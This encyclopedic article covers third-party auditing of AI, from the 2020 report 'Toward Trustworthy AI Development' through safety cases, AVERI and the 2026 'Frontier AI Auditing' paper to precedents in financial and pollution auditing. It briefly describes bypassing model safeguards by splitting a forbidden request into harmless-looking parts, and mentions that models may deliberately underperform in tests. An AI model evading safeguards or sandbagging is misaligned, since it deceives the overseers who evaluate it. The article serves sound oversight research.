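# Third-party auditing of AI in "Toward Trustworthy AI Development" (2020)

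## The 2020 report and its idea of a verifiable claim

In third-party auditing of artificial intelligence, an independent outside body checks whether an AI developer's conduct matches the developer's claims about it or an agreed standard. Such audits are routine in finance and air travel, but AI had no settled techniques for them in April 2020, when Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2020) proposed in *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* that a task force study how to conduct and fund them. This was the first of their ten recommendations, all intended to help people outside an AI company check the company's claims about itself.

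The 2020 report has 59 authors from 30 institutions. Some worked at OpenAI and Google, which build AI systems; others came from universities, policy institutes such as RAND, and Adelard, a private company that assesses the safety of engineered systems. Five corresponding authors led the writing: Miles Brundage and Gretchen Krueger of OpenAI, Shahar Avin and Haydn Belfield of Cambridge, and Jasmine Wang of the Montreal institute Mila, who did part of the work at OpenAI. OpenAI therefore had a large role in a proposal for audits that it would itself be subject to. According to a note on the first page, the other authors do not necessarily agree with everything in the report. Specialists drafted the parts on their own fields and outside reviewers commented on portions, but the report as a whole did not go through formal peer review.

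The report began as a workshop in San Francisco in April 2019, where 35 people from universities, industry labs and civil society discussed trust in AI development generally. As reviewers' comments came in, the writers kept narrowing the scope to "stay in our lane", and ended up with verifiable claims. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that fewer than a third of the participants were women and that people of colour were under-represented. They also say that they favoured mechanisms in which they had expertise. Their list of ten mechanisms is therefore better read as what this group knew how to improve than as a survey of everything that might help.

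"Toward Trustworthy AI Development" was a response to the spread of ethics principles, which more than 80 AI organisations had published by then, including Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Such principles are not binding, it is often unclear what action they require, and an outsider usually cannot tell whether a company is following them. Critics had started to speak of "ethics washing", the use of principles as cover. Belfield told the Financial Times, in remarks reproduced by the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge, that the group wanted to know "how to tell if these are really true". Brundage and colleagues compare the situation with flying, where passengers trust an aircraft because of the technologies, norms, laws and institutions around it, not because its manufacturer advertises a concern for safety. They acknowledge in a footnote that recent crashes had shown even that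 system to be imperfect. They do see some use in principles, since a company that publishes a code has accepted a standard for judging its own behaviour, and the more specific the code, the easier it is to catch a breach.

### What counts as verifiable

The 2020 report defines a verifiable claim as a falsifiable statement whose likelihood of being true people can judge by evidence and argument. The statement has to be precise enough that some finding could count against it. One sample claim in an appendix reads "We will adhere to the data usage protocols we have specified", and an auditor who could see the protocols and the data logs might well catch a violation. Another is a promise to act in line with society's interests, and it is hard to say what observation would refute that. The report itself criticizes developers' claims as often too vague to assess.

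"Verification" has a stricter meaning in computer science, where formal verification is a mathematical proof that software or hardware has a stated property, given certain assumptions. Brundage and colleagues use the word more loosely, for claims that will probably never be certain but that evidence can show to be likely or unlikely. They had practical grounds for this, since methods of proving things about machine-learning models were still new in 2020. Guarantees that a model would withstand hostile inputs typically covered only a limited range of inputs, and exact guarantees took too much computation for all but the smallest real tasks.

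Even a sound proof may not establish what the public takes a claim to mean. Differential privacy, a technique that adds statistical noise to data, limits what anyone can learn about whether a particular person's record is in a dataset. A customer who reads "your data is private" may expect that nobody will learn anything about them from the dataset, but the theorem does not guarantee that. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) still uses "verification" in a sense looser than mathematical proof, to mean confirming that a specific claim, commitment or property is true. It uses "evaluation" for measuring or analysing what a system or company is like.

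A developer should want its claims to be checkable partly because of its competitors. A company that cannot tell whether its rivals are cutting corners on safety has a reason to cut corners too, and Brundage and colleagues worry about such a race to the bottom in both commercial and military AI. They also argue that people affected by AI deserve to be able to scrutinise it, and that customers and policymakers can demand more once there is something to check. They expect that, without evidence, some people will trust AI blindly and others will reject it blindly, so society will use it too much in some places and too little in others.

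"Trust" is also defined narrowly, as one party's confidence in the reliability of another's claims, based on evidence about whether those or related claims are accurate. A developer is trustworthy if it routinely supplies enough of this evidence. This leaves out much of what people ordinarily mean by the word, since a company that documented a harmful product with complete honesty could still qualify. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* acknowledges this and describes verifiable claims as only part of trustworthy development, which also depends on a developer's values, its involvement of the communities it affects, the recourse it offers them, and the law. *Filling gaps in trustworthy development of AI* (Avin, Belfield and colleagues, 2021), a shorter update in *Science*, notes that trust in people and institutions rests on motives and integrity, but leaves motives mostly out of scope.

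### The ten mechanisms

"Toward Trustworthy AI Development" defines a "mechanism" as any process, system or approach that produces evidence about behaviour. Brundage and colleagues sort their mechanisms into institutions, software and hardware, and match each one to an obstacle that keeps outsiders from checking claims.

| Group | Mechanism | What it involves |
|---|---|---|
| Institutions | Third-party auditing | Independent outsiders check claims, with access to private information |
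| Institutions | Red team exercises | Testers imitate attackers in order to find flaws |
| Institutions | Bias and safety bounties | Developers pay outsiders who find and report problems |
| Institutions | Sharing of AI incidents | Developers publish cases of harmful or unexpected behaviour |
| Software | Audit trails | Logs record the steps of a system's design, testing and operation |
| Software | Interpretability | Researchers work out how and why a model produces its outputs |
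| Software | Privacy-preserving machine learning | Technical methods protect training data and models |
| Hardware | Secure hardware | Chip features shield data and models from theft and tampering |
| Hardware | High-precision compute measurement | A lab accounts in detail for the computing power behind one project |
| Hardware | Compute support for academia | Governments fund computing so that academics can test industry's claims |

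The entries overlap in practice, since an auditor would want the logs and could also judge the red team's work. Red teams and bounties were already common in computer security, while secure hardware for specialised AI chips still needed basic development. OpenAI said on publication that it would look to adopt several of the ten. By December 2021, Avin and colleagues had dropped all three hardware entries and kept the other seven.

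### Claims, arguments and evidence

To judge a claim from logs and test results, someone has to explain why those results bear on it. For this, Brundage and colleagues borrow Claims-Arguments-Evidence, a framework that engineers in aviation, nuclear power and defence use to reason about safety. These engineers use it to build assurance cases, which are documented arguments, with supporting evidence, for a top-level claim, such as that a nuclear power station is safe. An assurance case for a safety claim is usually called a safety case, and regulators often refuse to issue a safety certificate until they find this case convincing.

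A claim is a statement about a property of the system, and it normally breaks down into subclaims. A claim asserted without justification is an assumption, and the case should show it as one. Evidence can come from the design, the development process, past experience, tests or formal analysis, including mathematical proof. The argument links the evidence to the claim. It may be deterministic, probabilistic or qualitative, but in engineering it should be explicit, because critics can only challenge steps that are written down.

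Safety engineers call such an attack a defeater. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024) describes a defeater as a challenge that explains why the evidence may not support the claim. *Assurance 2.0* (2020), a manifesto on assurance methods from the same month as the 2020 report, makes the search for defeaters a documented part of the case. This is meant to counter confirmation bias, because people building a case for a system tend to interpret the evidence in its favour.

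Here is an illustrative example; the company, the model and the test results are fictional. The company announces, "Our model is safe." No test could contradict this, because the sentence names no harm, no conditions of use and no threshold. Choosing a harm helps. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, work with a top-level claim that reads "Deploying the AI system does not pose unacceptable cyber risk". That is better, although "unacceptable" still leaves the company a way out. So the company commits itself further:

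*Version 3 of our model, as the public uses it with its safeguards switched on, produces working attack code in fewer than 1 in 1,000 attempts by people who try to obtain it.*

An auditor could refute that claim. The company argues that the auditor writes requests of the kind attackers would make, and that if these are a fair sample of real attempts, the failure rate in the test is a guide to the failure rate in use. Its evidence is 3,000 independent attempts, none of which yielded working code, and records showing that the tested version is the one the public uses. If the true rate were exactly 1 in 1,000, the chance of 3,000 clean attempts in a row would be 0.999 to the power of 3,000, or about 5%, so a clean run is fairly strong evidence that the true rate is lower. A clean run of 300 would be very weak evidence, since it would happen about 74% of the time at that rate.

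Then the auditor splits a forbidden request into several harmless-looking ones and gets working code in 12 of 200 attempts, or 6%. If that success rate holds and more than about one in sixty real attempts uses this method, the overall rate is above 1 in 1,000 and the claim is false. Even if attackers use it less often, the argument for the claim is weaker, because the original 3,000 requests missed a method that works and so were probably not a fair sample. Learning that the company changed the safeguards a week after the test could weaken the argument just as much. The claim might still be true, but the evidence would be about a system that nobody is using.

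A real case has many more steps, and doubt accumulates over them. Barrett and colleagues took a small fragment of a cyber safety case, with seven components, and calculated that 95% confidence in the whole would require 99.3% confidence in each component, since 0.993 to the seventh power is about 0.95. With 95% confidence in each component, confidence in the whole would be only about 70%. Their calculation assumes that the components are independent and that the claim needs all of them, and they think several separate lines of support for one claim might do better. Still, very few judgements about what attackers will do next deserve 99.3% confidence.

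The evidence is also harder to obtain for AI than for most machines. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) attributes this to the opacity of modern models, which means that evidence about their behaviour has to come from tests rather than analytical derivation. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement-learning run continues, and described full safety cases as an "aspirational north star". The company doubts that they can easily become as rigorous as in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings unplanned complexity. Safety cases appeared in an appendix to the 2020 report and are now a leading developer's stated goal, though OpenAI does not claim to have reached it.

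### What verification leaves undone

Making the example refutable meant making it narrow. An auditor who confirms the 1-in-1,000 figure learns nothing about whether the model leaks private data or treats some users unfairly, and little about other forms of cyber misuse. Brundage and colleagues describe a tension between verifiability and generality, because narrow properties are easier to check but the public mostly cares about broad ones. They add that some important claims cannot be verified at all.

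People may not check a claim even when they can. Consumers who say they value privacy often keep using services that give them little of it, out of convenience or brand loyalty, and Brundage and colleagues do not think the burden should fall on consumers. Even if someone shows that a claim is false, the developer may be able to carry on as before, because the people harmed by the system may belong to marginalised communities without the political power to resist it. For these reasons, Brundage and colleagues want governments and standards organisations to align developers' incentives with the public interest. They say that regulation will have to make developers produce evidence for their important claims, restrict AI in settings that lack the technical and social safeguards for it, or give consumers more alternatives that fit their values.

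## The case for third-party audits, and who would carry them out

Much of the evidence about how a company built and tested an AI model sits inside the company. In the 2020 report, Brundage and colleagues make their case for third-party audits in under three pages, and it comes down to five steps:

1. Outsiders see too little of AI development to check many of the claims that developers make.
2. Developers have good reasons to keep some information private, such as trade secrets, personal data and details that would help people misuse a system.
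3. A developer's reports about itself are a poor substitute, because it has an incentive to look good.
4. An independent auditor can examine the private information, and will report on it truthfully if its reputation and professional standing depend on doing so.
5. The auditor can publish a conclusion without publishing the secrets.

If all five steps hold, audits can verify claims that nobody outside the company could otherwise check. Some of the steps are much more likely to hold than others.

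### Testing the argument

How much outsiders can see depends on the claim. Academics and campaigners have found flaws in AI products using only the access any customer has, and developers have fixed some of those flaws. But that access reveals nothing about a model that a company uses only internally. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) predicts that private information will matter more over time, partly because more capable models may deliberately underperform in tests.

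AI companies need to keep some information secret, such as the answer key to a test of bioweapons knowledge. But outsiders cannot tell a good reason for secrecy from an excuse, and Brundage and colleagues acknowledged in 2020 that legitimate concerns can also give developers an incentive to evade scrutiny. By 2026, Brundage and colleagues thought that legitimate reasons fell far short of explaining how little companies published about outside tests of their models. An auditor who has read the full document can judge whether the company removed too much, which strengthens the case for audits. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, did this in 2025, when it read unredacted safety material from Anthropic and commented publicly on whether the redactions were reasonable.

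Self-reporting can be reliable. In the EU, manufacturers of many products declare for themselves that they meet safety rules, but they have to test the product, keep the documentation and accept legal responsibility. Regulators make spot checks and can order recalls or fines, and high-risk products also need an outside assessor. The reliability of self-reporting therefore depends a lot on what happens to a company that gets its report wrong. But self-certification failed in aviation even though regulators oversaw it. Boeing certified 96% of the parts of its 737 MAX itself, and two crashes of that aircraft killed 346 people. Some Boeing employees were supposed to represent the regulator's interests inside the company, and in internal surveys 39% of them perceived "undue pressure" from management. Outside review is also useful when staff are honest, because they can share the same blind spots.

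The case for third-party audits depends mostly on the auditor. In 2020, Brundage and colleagues claimed only that auditors can help if they have enough information and strong incentives to be truthful. Neither condition was usually met at the end of 2025. According to *Frontier AI Auditing*, most evaluators had the same access as ordinary users, rarely had more than a few weeks to test, and depended on a developer's goodwill for access to its next model. That dependence gives evaluators a reason to soften their criticism, and the financial auditing profession has struggled for decades with how to pay and supervise auditors so that they resist such pressure.

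Even a well-placed and honest auditor can only report the worst behaviour its tests uncovered, and the model may be capable of worse. The auditor can therefore be much more confident that a company followed its release procedure than that the model is safe.

The last step is publication, after which the public relies on the auditor's word instead of the company's. Readers have little reason to trust an auditor they cannot identify, but some developers mention outside evaluators in their reports without naming them. Confidential contracts often limit what evaluators may disclose. The 2020 report said only that auditors' results "might be made publicly available".

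### Companies that claim very little

If audits only check developers' claims, companies may respond by making fewer of them. Suppose a developer's only safety claim is "we thought about safety before deploying this system", an example from *Frontier AI Auditing*. An auditor could confirm this from the minutes of one meeting, while a competitor that kept nine of ten specific promises would get a worse audit result.

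The 2026 reply is that auditors must also measure a company against standards it did not write, including laws and industry best practice. Brundage and colleagues add that transparency requirements, from governments or the private sector, could ensure there are meaningful claims to audit.

The 2020 report described auditing as a check of conduct against "relevant principles, regulations, or norms", and suggested that auditors could compare developers' efforts with an independent set of standards. But nobody had written standards detailed enough to use. That was still true in January 2026, when laws generally required a company to have some safety policy but specified little about its content. Without agreed criteria, an auditor has to decide for itself what is good enough, and a company that does badly can fairly complain that nobody told it the rules in advance.

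### Employees, contractors and uninvited outsiders

People use "third-party audit" for quite different arrangements. *Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024), a paper on AI audits in the EU, gives audits one of three labels based on the auditor's relationship with the developer. *Auditing Recommender Systems* (2023) uses the same three labels and describes a trade-off between access and independence.

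| Label | Who does the work | Usual access | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-party | The developer's own staff | Internal documents and data | They work for the company they are judging |
| Second-party | Contractors, such as a large accounting firm | May include internal documents and data | The developer is their client |
| Third-party | Organisations with no contract with the developer | Often only public products and data | They cannot see what the company keeps private |

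By these definitions, most of the audits that Brundage and colleagues describe are second-party audits, because an auditor who sees private information will normally sign a contract to protect it. They call any external, independent auditor "third-party", so when a company announces a third-party audit, it is worth asking who hired the auditor.

By contrast, Lam, Lange and colleagues (2024), in *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems*, do not regard outside scrutiny without adequate access as an audit in the conventional sense. They want auditors to have formal access and to reach a definite outcome, such as a pass or a fail, that others can act on.

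Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Outsider Oversight*, put more weight on people whom no developer invited. They describe a network of academics, civil society groups, investigative journalists, specialised law firms and regulators who already oversee algorithms from outside. In their view, policy proposals on auditing had given too little attention to third-party oversight despite its clear impact. They also warn that conflicts of interest can compromise AI audits, as they have compromised audits of companies' environmental and social records.

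An uninvited outsider can choose what to investigate, and the developer cannot replace them after a bad result. But the developer may be able to suspend their account or threaten to sue, so *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends legal protection for researchers who test systems in good faith. Both insiders and outsiders are needed. A journalist may discover that a chatbot gives users dangerous advice, but finding out whether the company knew before release probably requires access to its records.

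### Four forms of auditing

Brundage and colleagues list four possible forms of auditing and say there could be others. In one, developers are audited by an independent body that has government backing and the power to impose sanctions. Such a body would not have to stay on good terms with a developer to get access to its next model, but it would require supporting legislation and staff who understood the technology.

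"Toward Trustworthy AI Development" notes that auditing could also take place entirely within government, with several agencies involved. This could include one agency auditing another's AI system. The audit's independence would then depend on whether the first agency can embarrass the second without repercussions.

Governments now test private companies' models. The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation have found safety problems before release that developers then fixed. PYMNTS reports in *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* that NIST, the US standards agency, has also launched a programme that tests models on data they could not have been trained on. Developers choose whether to submit their models.

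*Frontier AI Auditing* argues against relying mainly on governments because agencies struggle to hire and keep specialists at public-sector salaries, they adapt slowly, and a single official auditor would concentrate power and make politically motivated investigations easier. These concerns are reasonable but weaker where an audit requires classified information or the power to enforce its findings. According to the paper, the most demanding audits would probably need government involvement.

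The third form is an audit by one or more private expert organisations. Brundage and colleagues favoured this form in 2026, with governments setting minimum requirements and punishing negligent auditors. Governments also see a role for outside evaluators. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the EU, calls them "crucial to supporting trusted adoption of advanced AI" in its *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026).

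The last form, internal auditing followed by public disclosure of some of the results, does not meet the 2020 report's own definition of a third-party audit, which requires an external and independent auditor. Internal auditors are employees of the organisation they audit. Including this form does not contradict the definition, because the list covers "auditing" in general, but it is odd. The argument for third-party audits begins from the poor incentives in self-reporting, and a company that publishes selected findings from its own staff is reporting on itself. In 2026, Brundage and colleagues stated that internal audit alone is not independent enough.

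Disclosure is still useful because it gives outsiders specific statements to test. The 2020 report mentions model cards, public documents about a model's properties, as something third-party auditors could build on.

### The task force and the regulatory market

In their first recommendation, Brundage and colleagues called for a task force in which developers, civil society organisations and policymakers would work together. They suggested that it decide which uses of AI to audit first, find ways to handle sensitive intellectual property, and balance standard procedures against the need to adapt as the technology changes. They thought shared research would be especially worthwhile because the same auditing process could work across companies and countries. They were asking little of developers, who could join the task force without agreeing to an audit.

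*Toward Trustworthy AI Development* also calls auditing a "meta-mechanism", because an auditor can assess the quality of a company's other safety efforts. If a company announces that a red team attacked its model and found little, an auditor could ask how skilled the testers were, how long they had and whether the company fixed what they found. A more recent example is BenchRisk, a tool for judging the quality of AI benchmarks. Brundage explains in *The Launch of AVERI* (2026) that an auditor could apply it to a company's private tests and vouch for their quality without revealing the test data.

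"Toward Trustworthy AI Development" suggests a "regulatory market" to connect audits with government policy and help pay for them. A government would set the outcome it wants, such as a certain level of safety in an industry. It would then create or support private organisations that compete to design and carry out the detailed technical oversight needed to achieve it. Specialists could then update their methods faster than legislators could update a law, while elected governments would still choose the goal.

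This only works if the government can tell whether a private regulator is achieving the goal, which is difficult for rare disasters. Suppose a government will tolerate one serious accident per decade, and a lax regulator allows an average of two. If accidents occur independently at a steady rate, there is still about a 37% chance that none will happen in the first five years. During that time the lax regulator would look excellent, and developers seeking lenient oversight could move their business to it. A government would therefore have to inspect how private regulators work as well as count accidents.

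Brundage and colleagues insist that private audits should complement government regulation, whether or not anyone creates such a market. The 2026 paper repeats this. An auditor can tell the public that a company broke its promises, but cannot make the company stop unless a law or contract gives it that power.

The recommendation named no convenor, budget or deadline for the task force, and it is unclear whether anyone set it up. Other organisations have since taken up much of its agenda.

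### From a proposal to organisations

In December 2025, eight organisations founded the AI Evaluator Forum to coordinate on shared standards. They were AVERI, the Collective Intelligence Project, Meridian Labs, METR, Princeton HAL, RAND, SecureBio and Transluce, all in the United States or the United Kingdom. The Forum does similar work to the proposed task force, but its founders were evaluators and research organisations, while the 2020 report called for AI developers to take part.

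The Forum's first standard, AEF-1 (2025), sets minimum operating conditions for independent evaluations. It covers matters such as the evaluator's identity, access, conflicts of interest, and any limits on what they may publish. Under the standard, evaluators should also be free to choose their own methods, which matters because a company that chooses the test can choose one its model will pass. Brundage considers AEF-1 an early "bronze standard" and wants a more detailed one for full audits. Brundage, his colleagues, and Elizabeth Barnes helped to write AEF-1. Brundage and Barnes also co-wrote the 2020 report, but this does not establish that one document grew out of the other.

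Brundage left OpenAI in October 2024 and cofounded the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), which launched publicly in January 2026. The nonprofit think tank promotes audits and develops standards and tools for them. It plans pilot audits but does not intend to become a regular auditor. According to *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (Kahn, 2026), AVERI had raised $7.5 million of the $13 million it wanted for 14 staff and two years of work. Its donors include employees of frontier AI companies, though not executives, and several of those companies have offered it free use of their models. Brundage told Kahn that, without outside pressure, AI companies "kind of write their own rules".

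*Frontier AI Auditing* was published when AVERI launched. In a frontier AI audit, as the paper defines it, independent outsiders rigorously check what a leading developer claims about safety and security, and also judge how well its models and conduct meet the standards that apply to them. Both require deep, secure access to non-public information. A system counts as "frontier" if it is general-purpose and at most a year behind the best. This definition excludes self-driving cars, which were among the 2020 report's first examples of auditable AI.

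The paper covers fewer developers than the 2020 report but looks at far more of each one. In 2020, Brundage and colleagues defined auditing in terms of an organisation's behaviour, but what they proposed to audit was mostly particular AI systems: how well they protect privacy, how thoroughly developers tested them, and where the data and labour came from. By 2026, Brundage and colleagues wanted auditors to treat the whole company as the main object of study, because an auditor can be right about a model and wrong about the company. They describe four ways this can happen:

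- The company runs many models, and the auditor examines the best-behaved one.
- The company changes a filter or adds a tool after the audit, so the findings no longer apply.
- Parts that are safe separately become dangerous together, as when software links a cautious model to a long series of tools.
- The public product is secure but the model's weights (the numbers that training produces) are not, so a thief could run the model without its safeguards.

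"Toward Trustworthy AI Development" calls for auditors to examine a company's computing hardware and governance as well as its models. Unexplained use of computing power, for instance, could point to a model that the company has not disclosed.

These are good reasons not to generalise from one model, but auditing a whole company runs into the tension between verifiability and generality that the 2020 report described. The claim that a company manages its risks well is much harder to test than a claim about one version of one model, because it is less clear what would refute it. *Frontier AI Auditing* calls for research on an organisation-wide safety case that could combine the different kinds of evidence. In January 2026 it reported no known explicit outside assessment of a frontier company's safety culture, and said that frontier AI auditing as it defined the term did not yet exist. Some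 evaluators gained closer access later that year.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) shares seven authors with the 2020 report but draws on it less than this overlap suggests. It cites the report for its definition of AI and on accounting for computing power. Its list of the auditing frameworks it builds on includes those of Raji and colleagues and Lam and colleagues, but not the 2020 report. The clearest acknowledgement is in the launch announcement, where Brundage links to the 2020 report and says it contains clues to the vision for AVERI.

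### Legal duties

Most of this work depended on developers' consent, but some rules now require outside checks. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) tells companies how to comply with the AI Act. Companies that sign it must obtain independent external evaluations of models that could pose "systemic risks", including after release. Kahn reports that they must also give the evaluators free access. The Act itself does not explicitly require audits of companies' evaluation procedures.

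The duty has two large gaps. Signing is voluntary, and Meta and the Chinese developers had not signed by January 2026. The duty also binds signatories only to the extent that they can find qualified evaluators. Brundage and colleagues estimated that specialised nonprofits and government institutes had only a few hundred full-time staff working on frontier AI safety evaluation.

Illinois has gone further with SB 315, which became law in July 2026 and takes effect at the start of 2027. From 2028, it will require large frontier developers to have an independent audit every year. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026), describes it as the first state law with such a requirement. The EU requires outside evaluations of particular models, whereas Illinois requires audits of the developers themselves, which is closer to what Brundage and colleagues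 proposed. This similarity does not show that their proposals influenced the law.

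## Financial auditing as a model, and what keeps auditors honest

Listed companies have to hire outside auditors to check their accounts, so finance is an obvious precedent for auditing AI. In the 2020 report, Brundage and colleagues say very little about this precedent. They write that auditing has promoted consistency and accountability in finance and air travel, and that reputation helps keep financial auditors honest because companies prefer to hire credible ones. They want governments, civil society and others to hold AI auditors accountable, but give few details. They ask who would pay for audits (audited companies, large firms in the industry or taxpayers) and how auditing could become self-sustaining, but do not discuss whether an auditor might go easy on a company that pays its fees.

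"Toward Trustworthy AI Development" also leaves Enron out of its discussion of auditing. Enron was an American energy company that went bankrupt in December 2001 after using partnerships run by its executives to hide debts and losses. The omission is strange because the one study the paper cites on auditors' reputations is about Enron's auditor.

### What the cited study found

*Who Cares about Auditor Reputation?* (Barton, 2005) examines when clients left Arthur Andersen, then one of the five largest accounting firms, after the Enron scandal. If companies value an auditor's reputation, those with the most to lose from doubts about their accounts should leave first. To some extent they did, since companies left sooner if they had more press coverage, more analysts following them and more institutional shareholders, or had recently raised more money from investors. Most of these companies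 moved to another of the five largest firms.

But about 95% of the clients in the sample switched only after prosecutors indicted Andersen on 14 March 2002. By then Enron had been bankrupt for more than three months. Nearly six weeks had also passed since investigators for Enron's board reported that Andersen did not appear to have fulfilled its professional responsibilities, according to CNN Money's *Enron scathed in report* (2002). Some of the delay may have an innocent explanation, since Andersen was still auditing many companies' 2001 accounts. Still, a client that leaves after an indictment may simply be worried that its auditor will not survive.

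Other studies suggest that reputation matters. *Auditor Reputation, Auditor Independence, and the Stock-Market Impact of Andersen's Indictment* (Krishnamurthy, Zhou and Zhou, 2006) found that the share prices of Andersen's clients fell on news of the indictment, and fell further where there was more reason to doubt Andersen's independence. In the United States, the effect of reputation is hard to separate from the fear of lawsuits, because the largest auditors have the most to lose from both lawsuits and a damaged reputation. *Audit Quality and Auditor Reputation* (Skinner and Srinivasan) therefore looked at Japan, where auditors faced almost no legal liability. About a quarter of the clients of ChuoAoyama, a large audit firm, left after it was suspended over a fraud at the cosmetics company Kanebo.

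All three studies describe what happened after an auditor's reputation had suffered. The argument for AI audits also depends on auditors being careful beforehand because they fear such damage.

### Enron, Wirecard and conflicts of interest

Andersen approved Enron's misleading accounts even though it had a valuable reputation to protect and was subject to regulation. Auditors had to follow detailed professional standards, and both government agencies and professional organisations oversaw them (Congressional Research Service, 2002).

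Enron paid Andersen about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting, according to *Frontier AI Auditing*. This created two conflicts of interest. First, Andersen had to audit work it had helped to design, so criticising Enron's arrangements could mean criticising its own advice. CNN Money reported fees of $5.7 million connected with the partnerships. Second, Andersen could have lost about $52 million in fees if an honest audit had led Enron to dismiss it.

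Andersen rejected the findings of Enron's board, and one of Andersen's managing partners called the board's report "nothing more than a self-review". Concern about self-review is also the usual reason for hiring an outside auditor.

In 2026, Brundage and colleagues used Enron and Wirecard to illustrate what happens when auditors get most of their revenue from a few large clients. That description doesn't quite fit Enron's auditor, Andersen, which earned billions of dollars a year, only $52 million of it from Enron. The dependence was probably greatest among the partners who handled the Enron account. They stood to lose an important client immediately, while any damage to Andersen's reputation would come later, if at all, and would fall on the whole firm. A firm's reputation can therefore be very valuable without doing much to restrain the people who run a particular audit.

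Wirecard, a German payments company, collapsed in June 2020, two months after "Toward Trustworthy AI Development" came out. It admitted that €1.9 billion supposedly in its bank accounts probably did not exist. EY, one of the four largest accounting firms, had audited and approved its accounts for years. Auditors knew what had happened to Andersen, but that did not prevent another very large failure.

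### What Sarbanes-Oxley changed

The US Congress responded to Enron and other scandals with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. The act restricts the other services auditors can sell to the companies they audit, which mainly addresses the problem of auditors reviewing their own work. It also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a private nonprofit that decides who may audit listed companies, inspects their audits, investigates failures and imposes fines.

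Congress did not change who pays auditors. It also declined to make companies change auditors every few years, although three former chairmen of the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial regulator, had testified in favour of this. Under mandatory rotation, an auditor who must leave soon has less future income to protect, but a new auditor has to learn how the company works and may miss things in the meantime. In *An Analysis of Forced Auditor Change*, Blouin, Grein and Rountree studied former Andersen clients that cut ties with the firm, and found no support for the idea that mandatory rotation improves financial reporting.

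According to Brundage and colleagues, auditors still depend on their clients, and PCAOB inspectors have repeatedly found carelessness and a box-ticking approach that can miss larger problems. The reforms made it harder for an auditor to combine roles as Andersen did, but a client can still drop an auditor who displeases it.

### What an audit promises

Even a good financial audit provides only **reasonable assurance**, a high but not absolute level of confidence that the accounts contain no material misstatement. A misstatement is material if it is large enough to affect the decisions of people who rely on the accounts.

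Auditors also distinguish unintentional errors, such as counting the same sale twice, from deliberate fraud, such as inventing the customer. Checking a sample of records can work well against errors because nobody is trying to hide them, but a fraudster may forge the records in the sample. Similarly, an AI company might give an auditor the wrong version of a model by mistake, or deliberately supply a safer version than the one it sells. The auditor would need much stronger evidence to rule out deliberate substitution.

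Auditors don't undertake to show that a company is free of fraud, but many people believe that a clean audit means it is. The profession calls this the **expectations gap**. Brundage and colleagues conclude that AI audits should either state that they do not cover some kinds of deception or include the unusually deep access and effort needed to detect them. Otherwise the public may take "audited" to mean "safe", and a company could benefit from that confusion without lying.

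### An experiment with pollution auditors

The best evidence on how to change auditors' incentives comes from factories in India. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran a two-year experiment with Gujarat's environmental regulator, described in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). Since 1996, highly polluting plants in the state had been required to hire private auditors to measure their emissions three times a year.

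The system had strict rules on paper. Auditors needed relevant degrees and a new certificate every two years, could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certification for inaccurate reports. But plants chose and paid their own auditors, and few people checked the auditors' work. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type in the study, cost about 40,000. Many auditors probably did not take all the measurements they reported.

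The experiment covered 473 plants. Duflo and colleagues randomly placed 233 of them under new rules and left 240 under the old ones. The new rules had four parts:

- **Random assignment.** Researchers chose the auditor, and the plant could not replace them.
- **Central payment.** Auditors received a fixed 45,000 rupees per audit from a common fund in the first year, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
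- **Back-checks.** Independent engineers made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- **Pay for accuracy.** In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Late in the second year, the researchers also arranged back-checks at plants under the old rules, so they could compare auditors' reports with independent readings in both groups. The results for particulate matter, an air pollutant, show how auditors had been cheating. They favoured readings just under the legal limit, which made a plant look compliant without looking suspiciously clean:

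| Share of particulate readings between 75% and 100% of the legal limit | Auditors' reports | Back-checks |
|---|---|---|
| Old rules | 73% | 19% |
| New rules | 39% | 14% |

Under the old rules, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the particulate limit, but 59% of back-check readings were above it. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as compliant. The new rules reduced this by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Duflo and colleagues found that audit firms working under both sets of rules at once reported higher pollution under the new ones. This suggests that the incentives changed the auditors' behaviour, and that the result did not come from more honest firms joining the scheme.

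The plants' average pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, mostly because the dirtiest plants cut their emissions. The regulator had a record of punishing serious violations, sometimes by cutting off electricity and water, so plants had a reason to care about accurate reports.

The experiment tested the four changes together, so its results don't show how much each one contributed. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes support each other. For example, higher pay alone would not stop a plant from bribing its auditor, and with only back-checks, auditors would still want to please the plants that might hire them again. They also warn that the results may not carry over to other industries.

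Even so, the experiment shows a weakness in the argument that reputation keeps auditors honest. Under the old rules, auditors in Gujarat had good reason to care about their reputation, but they benefited from being known as lenient, because the plants they audited were their customers. Reputation helps the public only if the people choosing the auditor want the truth, or if investors and others will punish them for choosing a bad one.

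### Where the comparison with finance breaks down

Like the more visible companies in Barton's study, AI companies that need money from investors have some reason to want a credible auditor. But AI auditors lack several things that financial auditors can take for granted.

Financial auditors compare a company's accounts with agreed accounting rules, and have established ways to decide whether a misstatement is material. AI auditors have neither. Suppose a safeguard fails in 2% of tests instead of the 1% the company reported. Whether this matters depends on what the model can do when the safeguard fails, how many people will try to break it and how much harm they could cause. Two careful, honest auditors could disagree about all of these.

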